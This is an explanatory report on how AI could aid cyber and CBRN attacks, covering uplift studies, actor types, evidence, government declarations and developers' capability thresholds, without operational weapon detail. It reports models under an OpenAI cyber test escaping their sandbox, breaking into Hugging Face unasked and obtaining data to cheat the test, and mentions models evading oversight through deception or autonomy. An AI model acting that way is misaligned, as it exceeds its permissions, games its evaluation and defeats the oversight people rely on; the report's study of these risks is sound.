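# AI help in planning cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks: evidence, safeguards and governance

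## What cyber and CBRN misuse of AI means

Cyber and CBRN misuse of AI is the use of artificial intelligence to help plan or carry out attacks on computer systems, or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The AI in question is mostly the general-purpose kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, which developers did not build for attacks. The worry is that skills useful in science and software work are also useful to people who mean harm.

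CBRN weapons have little in common beyond their potential for mass harm. A chemical weapon uses toxic chemicals to injure or kill. A biological weapon is a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or fungus) or a toxin released deliberately to cause disease or death. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) extends that definition to attacks on animals and plants. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms.

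A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer system, network or device, for example to steal or destroy information. The more formal phrase, "offensive cyber operation", comes from the military. The US Department of Defense uses it for operations that project power by applying force in and through cyberspace, and has a separate category for defending friendly networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* lists the effects in US doctrine, which include degrading, disrupting or destroying a target, and taking control of an adversary's information or systems. AI researchers use the phrase more loosely, for criminals and spies as well as armed forces, and for theft as well as damage.

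Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A model that was at the frontier in mid-2025 is ordinary now. Many of these models also work as agents, which use software tools to act over many steps instead of only answering questions. An agent can create files, run programs, use the web and hand tasks to other agents with little supervision. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists this move from passive tool to agent as one way the present differs from earlier upheavals in computer security.

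Nearly every capability at issue is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The clearest example is security testing, in which companies pay specialists to attack their networks so that they can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. An AI that finds flaws quickly helps both the tester and the criminal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a benign use in a contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, where AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

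Vaccine research is dual-use too, because vaccine designers and people who want to cause disease both want to understand the pathogen. Vaccine designers want to know how a virus is built and how it is likely to change, and specialised AI tools can predict properties of pathogens from biological data. Blocking every request on these subjects would therefore hamper defenders and medical researchers as well as attackers, which is why Bengio and colleagues describe dual use as a central difficulty for policy in both fields.

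### Four roles for an AI system

How much skill and labour a human attacker still has to bring depends on what the AI does.

The most basic help a model can give is to explain or summarise information. Much of that information is already online, so the model helps by providing it faster and bringing scattered material together. A model can also advise on a plan by fitting knowledge to one person's circumstances, comparing options and responding to reports of what went wrong. Such advice can convey some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

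An AI system can also coordinate the work by breaking a goal into tasks, assigning them to software tools, other agents or people, and tracking the results. An agent can carry out steps itself by running commands and responding to their output.

There is no standard version of this scale. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, built at the US research organisation MITRE, for testing models on offensive cyber work. The framework includes three uses of AI, which the security news site GBHackers (2025) lists as knowledge assistant, co-orchestration with other tools, and autonomous operation. The security company Sophos sorts attacks into AI-generated, AI-augmented and AI-orchestrated. In an AI-generated attack, the AI makes one item, such as a fake website, and a person takes over. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the person does little more than choose the goal.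 A single operation can mix all of these.

Recorded cyber misuse increasingly involves AI coordinating and carrying out attacks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in August 2025 that attackers were using AI to perform sophisticated cyberattacks as well as to get advice on them. That November it disclosed an espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI directly executed or orchestrated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

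Two studies from the research institute RAND suggest how much it matters whether AI advises a person or does the hacking itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports a trial with people below expert level. Participants tried "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They had eight hours and advice from the best chatbots of August 2025, but showed no statistically significant gain from AI, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent, running newer models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less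 than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

The comparison changes two things at once, because the models were newer and also did more of the task. The researchers also ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting new novices. Still, the agent removed the need to master a task that novices could not master in a working day with an AI adviser.

### Software and physical work

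AI can carry out a cyber operation itself because everything it has to act on is software. Models also train heavily on code, and code is easy to check automatically, which CSIS gives as a reason these skills have improved faster than others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had found a way out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's staff had not set as a target. There the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

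Someone building a CBRN weapon still has to obtain materials, use equipment and get through the failures that come with any practical work, whatever a model explains. This limit is clearest for nuclear weapons. As CSIS puts it, a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material.

A benign biology experiment illustrates the gap between designing a virus with AI and making one that works. Researchers used AI models to design genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 were viable. Getting from the designs to viable viruses took expert staff, DNA synthesis and a great deal of laboratory screening.

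The two domains are not entirely separate. Agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, as Bengio and colleagues note, and automation may eventually take over more of the manual work. A cyber operation that runs entirely in software can have physical effects if the target is a hospital or a power grid. But an attacker with only a laptop and a capable agent may have most of what a cyber operation needs, while having relatively little of what a CBRN weapon needs.

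### Uplift, ability and harm

Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than with the other resources they would have had, so it depends on what those resources are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 novices complete a task using the internet alone, and 15 in 100 do so when they also have a new model. The uplift is five percentage points. If 14 in 100 would have managed with last year's model, the new one adds only one point. The five-point figure shows whether AI helps at all, but someone deciding whether to release the new model needs the one-point figure. Marginal risk is the danger that releasing one more model adds to what existing technology already poses.

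The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in success rates or in odds (successes divided by failures). In the invented example, the new model multiplies the success rate by 1.5 but the odds by about 1.6, and the difference can be much greater for larger effects. CSIS cites a biology study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Without the baseline success rate, a reader cannot tell whether that means, for example, a rise from 1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent or from 40 per cent to about 76 per cent.

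Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. RAND's covers any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute limits the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between one model version and the next. Anthropic's misuse reports use it for the extra harm that an attacker caused with AI. Its analysts have to judge this harm by speed, scale and depth, because they cannot observe the same attack without AI. Even in a proper trial, people assigned to work without AI may secretly consult a chatbot, which makes the comparison less reliable.

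The comparison also depends on whose performance is being measured. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is a clear concept only if a study describes the actor, including their motives and resources.

A model's ability to help is separate from its willingness, meaning how it responds to a request, which depends largely on its training. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) covers both the breadth of the model's security knowledge and its willingness to turn that knowledge into real attacks. A model may have the relevant knowledge but refuse to give it, and users sometimes get around refusals, so some trials use models without the usual safeguards. Developers also refer to ability when they set capability thresholds, the levels at which they have said stronger protections apply.

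Even with a capable and compliant model, actual harm requires someone to want it, supply whatever the AI cannot, and get past the target's defences. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* accordingly treats a capability as neutral in itself, and risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit that view easily, because no person intended it. CSIS handles the case by distinguishing misuse from misalignment, the failure of a model to behave as its developers and users intended, while accepting that a single event can combine dangerous capability with misalignment.

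### Who the actors are

According to CSIS, every actor already has some of what an attack requires, such as money, expertise, materials or staff. AI can help fill the gaps, but these vary a great deal between actors.

A lone novice, meaning someone without specialist training in the field, lacks almost everything an attack requires. Advice from AI may help a novice a little, and an AI agent that carries out the work may help a lot, but neither provides a laboratory. A trained specialist already has the knowledge and perhaps a workplace, so AI is more likely to save them time. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that in cyber operations, experts mostly use AI to work faster, while non-experts rely on it for planning, troubleshooting and orchestration.

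Criminal groups usually want money. They can divide labour and buy tools, and can use AI in place of staff. A state programme already has personnel, facilities and legal authority, and may use AI to run more operations at once or to work through hard technical problems. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* gives some idea of the gap between a lone attacker and a serious state team. It counts cyber agents as highly autonomous if they can carry out operations that now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months, on a budget of at least a million dollars.

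AI is blurring these categories in cyber attacks. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. It believes such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, so investigators can no longer infer who is behind an attack from its sophistication. In biology and chemistry, Bengio and colleagues report continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or brings in new people.

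### What counts as evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score a model. For its cyber tests, Amazon combined public question-and-answer sets with forty capture-the-flag challenges and counted the share that the model solved in a single response. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. However, scores can be inflated if the answers were in a model's training data, and most benchmarks test skills in isolation. Kouremetis and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90 per cent of their hard multiple-choice questions on offensive cyber knowledge, but their test did not measure whether the model could conduct an operation.

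The most direct way to measure uplift is a human trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and compares their results. Trials are slow, so the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear, as happened at RAND. In biology and chemistry, national laws and weapons treaties limit what researchers can test. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer how the results apply to dangerous ones.

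Simulated exercises test longer sequences of action. In cyber work, these usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attack and defence. Kouremetis and colleagues used one at MITRE to test models as agents. A range is closer to a real operation than a quiz is, but many ranges have no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that models have become too capable for undefended ranges to test them well, and that tests now need live defenders, which makes them much more expensive.

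Incident reports describe what people have done with AI outside the laboratory, and no test can replace them, but the published cases are a selected sample. A developer sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic, for example, says it picked its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical ones. A rise in reported attacks may also reflect better detection. Governments often classify data on chemical and biological weapons, especially where states are involved, so the public record contains little about the actors with the most resources.

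## Why governments and developers put these dangers first

Governments drew up their lists of AI dangers before most of this evidence existed. In one week in autumn 2023, the United States, the G7 group of wealthy democracies and a summit at Bletchley Park in England each produced a text on advanced AI. All three texts singled out cyber and biological risks, but they differed in how they treated chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

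### What each text named

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) has the most exact wording. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons, models that enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and models that evade human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

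President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave biology special treatment. Developers had to report their safety tests to the government, and until official guidance existed, the reports had to include any tests on biological weapons and software flaws. That interim list left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the Department of Energy had to develop tests that covered nuclear and chemical threats. For most models, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³, a thousandth of that. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A 2026 order again treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

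The G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists risks that developers should test for, particularly before release. CBRN risks come first and offensive cyber capabilities second, with the caveat that such cyber capabilities have defensive uses and may belong in a product. Later entries include interference with critical infrastructure, self-replicating models, bias and disinformation.

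*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is vaguer but had wider support, from 28 countries including China, India and the United States. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration does not mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

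Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul in May 2024 and tried to describe what would make a risk "severe". Their statement, published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives the examples of a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors pursue chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. It does not include cyber attacks among its examples. The British and South Korean governments announced the separate *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies signed and which does not mention weapons. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

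Developers made similar choices about which dangers to cover. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them list cyber attacks, and an eleventh, from Cohere, mentions malware. Six use the full CBRN category, while five mention only biological threats or only biological and chemical ones.

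### The reasons, weapon by weapon

None of the government texts fully argues for its choices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a developer's document, comes closest. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm was not possible with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

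The potential scale of harm is the strongest reason to prioritize biological weapons, because a contagious pathogen multiplies after its release. OpenAI estimates that a new, highly lethal agent that spreads easily could kill millions. The harm from a chemical attack is limited by the amount of chemical used, and OpenAI gives biological tests priority over chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. A nuclear explosion can destroy a city, but a radiological weapon would ordinarily kill far fewer people. Cyber attacks more easily meet the financial part of OpenAI's definition, though the company also warns of catastrophe if attackers got into military or industrial systems.

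Irreversibility is a weaker way to tell the dangers apart, since no death can be undone. The dangers differ in what people can still do afterwards. The victim of a cyber attack can often restore systems and fix the flaw, but can't make stolen secrets secret again. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Chemical weapons meet OpenAI's test because their harm is immediate. Radioactive contamination may last for years, but it stays where people can find it and clean it up. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall them, according to Bengio and colleagues as summarised on the legal blog Inside Privacy. That is a reason for caution about any misuse of an open-weight model, including fraud.

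Cyber attacks and contagious diseases can spread faster than the other dangers. A flaw in popular software exposes all its users at once, and one program can attack many of them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that AI could enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Chemicals, toxins and radioactive material do not copy themselves, and some pathogens rarely pass between people. A nuclear explosion does its damage almost instantly, but each further explosion requires another weapon.

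The official texts rely most on the argument that expertise is scarce. The US order and the Hiroshima code both describe AI lowering barriers to weapons, which matters only if a lack of skill now holds people back. It often does in cyber attacks, where an AI agent can supply the skill and do the work. But attackers could buy some of that skill even before agents existed. Underground markets now sell ready-made AI tools that further reduce the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release.

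The case in biology rests more on expert judgement. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two or three years. They thought the main threat was that AI would lower barriers for less skilled actors and states, and they worried more about pandemics than chemical attacks. A survey cannot show whether those barriers are mostly a lack of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues find substantial uncertainty for both biological and chemical weapons because they are hard to make in practice. The argument is weakest for nuclear weapons, because someone who knows how to build one still needs fissile material. A radiological weapon takes less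 skill, but an attacker still has to obtain the radioactive source.

Another reason to put these dangers first, as much practical as moral, is that developers can test for them before release. A government can ask a developer to test a model for hacking skill, but a test for the model's effect on public trust ten years later is hard to imagine. Cyber skills are the easiest to test because a simulated network can closely resemble the real target. Biological and chemical tests rely on harmless substitutes. Secrecy hampers testing models for nuclear dangers, and OpenAI cites the difficulty of handling classified information in its plans for nuclear and radiological threats. It keeps both in a lower tier, for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria.

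For cyber attacks, though, testing before release may now come too late. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. OpenAI now treats training and testing as dangerous in themselves. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level, in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, isolated its research systems more tightly, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

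### More general and more autonomous AI

Plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover the same dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which defines AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. It gives substantial help with cyber attacks as an example of a risk that might be unacceptable. According to METR, the AI company Magic's safety framework, called the "AGI Readiness Policy", covers cyber attacks, automated AI research, models that replicate themselves and potentially biological weapons.

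One reason to keep them is that an attack usually requires success at several steps, and a broadly competent system could help with all of them. As an invented example, suppose a plot has five independent steps and the plotters have a 50 per cent chance at each. Their overall chance of success is about 3 per cent. If AI raises their chance at one step to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises only to about 6 per cent. If it does so at every step, the overall chance rises to about 59 per cent. A model that only answers questions may therefore add little, while one that also plans, writes software, directs equipment and corrects mistakes could add a great deal.

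A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps a novice create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI also studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It worries that a model with both autonomy and strong cyber skills could get past the company's own monitoring, which would make every other risk, including biological weapons, harder to track.

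General competence does not remove every obstacle. Suppose the fifth step in the invented plot is obtaining fissile material, and the chance of success at that step stays at 1 per cent. Even if the chance at each of the other four steps rises to 90 per cent, the whole plot still has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. This is why more capable AI changes the outlook for nuclear weapons less than for biological ones, at least until it can also help people obtain materials.

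Bettelheim and Owens report that some researchers would avoid building systems that are both general and autonomous. These researchers prefer systems built for one scientific purpose, such as Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, which does not act as an agent. Such systems would preserve part of the scientific benefit, but specialised biological models can also be dangerous, which is why the 2023 US order gave them a lower reporting threshold.

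### Objections to the list

Critics complain that spectacular dangers crowd out more likely ones, and the incident record gives them some support. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which logged about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The records include deepfake fraud, impersonation and false content, and the report notes that biological misuse has not produced frequent incidents of that kind. Because the records count news coverage, they are a poor guide to how fast the harm is growing, but the gap between these incidents and biological misuse is too large to be an accident of reporting.

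The objection fails for cyber attacks because they are already a common harm. For biological weapons, the World Internet Conference sensibly proposes matching the response to the danger. Frequent, localised harms such as fraud need quick reporting and containment. Harms that are both urgent and hard to reverse need testing before deployment, because waiting to count incidents would mean acting after the damage was done. Governments can do both. In 2023, Biden's order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and workers' rights, and the Bletchley countries called issues such as bias and privacy "critically important".

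Attention is still limited, as the World Internet Conference accepts, and developers do stop tracking some risks. Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's first framework, but the 2025 version dropped it, although the company maintains that its wider safety work covers lesser harms. The category then returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations. So the worry that the most severe dangers crowd out others has some basis inside companies, and regulation can counteract this.

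A more political objection is that the list suits developers because it directs attention to future catastrophes, which companies measure with their own tests, and away from their market power and present conduct. The Seoul commitments do leave each company to set its own thresholds. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to give governments access to models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three had not yet given the UK institute access. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises OpenAI's thresholds, "especially for cyber", and points out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

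These are good reasons to distrust self-regulation, but they do not show that these are the wrong dangers to put first. Governments with very different interests endorsed the Bletchley text. Biden's order required reports from developers, but also addressed dominant firms' use of chips, computing power and data against competitors. Acting on the list can also cost a developer money. OpenAI puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored, and reports great cost and delay to its research. Those are the company's own figures, and an announcement that a model may be dangerously capable is also a kind of advertisement. Outside control over the thresholds and the tests would answer the objection.

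Critics are largely right that "CBRN" groups dissimilar threats, and governments and developers have moved towards separating them. OpenAI's first framework had a single CBRN category, but its 2025 version separated biological and chemical threats from nuclear and radiological ones. The Seoul ministers named only chemical and biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues give those two a section of their report but have no equivalent section for nuclear and radiological weapons. Yet OpenAI's later document for regulators went back to the joint label. The label is convenient for assigning responsibility within a company or a government, but a single "CBRN risk" rating can obscure a serious biological risk when the nuclear risk is small.

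## How capability is turned into an estimate of risk

A rating such as "low risk" combines what a model can do with guesses about what people will do. Analysts start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what stands in their way and where AI could change that. In its simplest form, this becomes a multiplication:

expected harm = number of potential attackers × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success

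Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would like to carry out some attack. Each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and a success kills 10,000 people. Multiplying these numbers gives an average of 100 deaths a year, but the deaths would come from a single attack about once a century, with none in nearly every other year.

AI most directly raises the chance that an attack succeeds, by supplying knowledge, catching mistakes or, in cyber attacks, doing the work. It could also lead more people to try, because someone who expects help with the hard parts has less reason to give up. Successful attacks may also do more harm, if an AI agent lets a criminal target hundreds of companies instead of one. AI probably has less effect on how many people want to cause mass harm. These effects multiply, so if AI doubled both the chance of an attempt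 and the chance of success, expected harm in the example would rise from 100 deaths a year to 400. Better defences, including those that use AI, lower the same factors.

Some of these terms are much easier to estimate than others. A developer can test how a model affects someone's success at a task, but nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and major CBRN attacks are too rare for past cases to help much. Estimates of the overall risk therefore rest on judgement. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, estimated the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, meaning more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The two groups roughly agreed about the existing risk but disagreed about how much AI would increase it. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per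 cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, while the median superforecaster's rose only from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent.

### Relative uplift and absolute risk

A large uplift does not always mean a large risk. The earlier invented plot, with five stages and a 50 per cent chance at each, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at two of the stages to 90 per cent, the overall chance becomes 10.1 per cent, or 3.24 times as high. If one of the stages AI does not help with has a 1 per cent chance of success instead of 50, the same help still makes the plot 3.24 times as likely to succeed, but the overall chance rises only from about 0.06 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

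| Plot | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage starts at 50% | 3.125% | 10.125% | 3.24 | 7 percentage points |
| One unaided stage is at 1% | 0.0625% | 0.2025% | 3.24 | 0.14 percentage points |

The ratio stays the same because the hard stage reduces both chances by the same factor, but the absolute chance of success is fifty times smaller. A trial that covered only the two aided stages would measure the same uplift in both plots and would not show that the hard stage existed. A small chance is not always safe to ignore, because a thousand attempts at 0.2 per cent would still produce about two successes.

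AI has the most room to improve an attacker's chances at the hardest stage of an attack. It can at most double a 50 per cent chance of completing a stage, while a 1 per cent chance could in principle rise a hundredfold. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a model helps with the stage where most plots fail or only with stages that people often manage anyway.

This arithmetic assumes that the stages are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. In real plots they rarely are, because the same people attempt every stage. Suppose half of all groups are competent, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each stage, and half are incompetent, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance at each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying that average over five stages gives an overall success rate of about 3 per cent. The true rate is about 30 per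 cent, because 59 per cent of the competent groups get through all five stages and almost none of the others do.

Retries also raise the odds of success. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of passing a stage on each attempt has a 94 per cent chance of passing it within four independent attempts. An AI agent can retry a software task with little time or expense, while a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and time. Other links between stages lower the odds. An arrest ends every remaining stage, and a group that relies on one model throughout may carry the same mistake from stage to stage, or lose all its help when the developer closes its account. The result of the multiplication is therefore not a forecast, though it is still useful for showing which obstacles matter.

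### The developers' thresholds

Developers mostly avoid the full calculation by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which let a company act on what it can test without knowing how many attackers there are. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry, and another pair for cyber. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework that contains them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one misuse threshold for CBRN weapons and one for cyber attacks.

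| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with potential for catastrophe | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, constant testing of safeguards, protection against theft of the model |
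| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The model replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Enough to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls, and misuse safeguards before release |
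| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full process without a person | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Not specified | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | As for High biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
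| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal approval of a safety argument before general release |
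| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Internal approval of a safety argument before general release |

The companies agree most closely about biology. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High threshold both concern much the same person, someone with some scientific training but no experience with weapons. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its size, because it refers to "expected harm". This describes the risk better but is harder to test, because no experiment on a model can measure how many people will attempt an attack.

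Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on cyber attacks. Anthropic has no separate threshold for them, nor for radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy does have a threshold for automated research in fields that include weapons development, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research. A large gain in hacking ability would therefore not by itself cross any of Anthropic's thresholds, but it could lead OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying who would benefit, which makes sense for agents that need little help from a person. In a separate document for regulators, OpenAI does name small organisations as the beneficiary for its middle cyber tier.

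That document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than OpenAI's own framework does. Its definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

OpenAI measures the help its models give with biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons. A fixed date matters because if a developer compared each model only with the previous one, every release could look like a small step, even if capability had risen a lot over the whole series.

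Drift can also come from comparing a model with its competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates the marginal risk of its own models from the "absolute" risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose ten companies release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, though together they created the danger. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to approve any risk report in which marginal risk is a major factor in the decision to go ahead.

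Anthropic has nonetheless moved towards that kind of reasoning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer be able to resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require level four on RAND's five-level security scale. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but any developer could use it, and thresholds will restrain developers less as more of them do.

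### From "shown to be dangerous" to "cannot be ruled out"

Developers need a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. They have moved towards giving the model stronger protections unless they can show that it is below the threshold, instead of adding protections only after tests show that it has crossed it.

Anthropic changed its written policy in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from early 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found them adequate. If it was unclear whether a model was far enough away, the company could therefore deploy it only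 with the stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included security controls for the model itself and classifiers to block a narrow range of help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the protections as precautionary. The model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

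The evidence was suggestive but well short of proof. In Anthropic's trial of planning on paper, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. The company associated significant risk with a fivefold gain. The research group Epoch AI pointed out that the internet-only group had scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold gain would require an impossible score of 125 per cent. A ratio is a poor threshold when the baseline score is high enough to make it unreachable.

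OpenAI reached the same position in the summer of 2025. In June it set out extra safeguards, outside testing and security controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It then treated two models as High in biology and chemistry, ChatGPT agent (a version of its chatbot that could act on the web) in July and GPT-5 in August, although it had no definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI has since described this as its practice when it is "unable to rule out" that a model has reached a new threshold, even without direct evidence that it has.

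A model that fails an easy test of laboratory knowledge is unlikely to be much use to a novice, but passing does not show that the model could guide someone through real work. As models pass more of these tests, developers can no longer rule danger out, long before they have a way of confirming it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get results from it.

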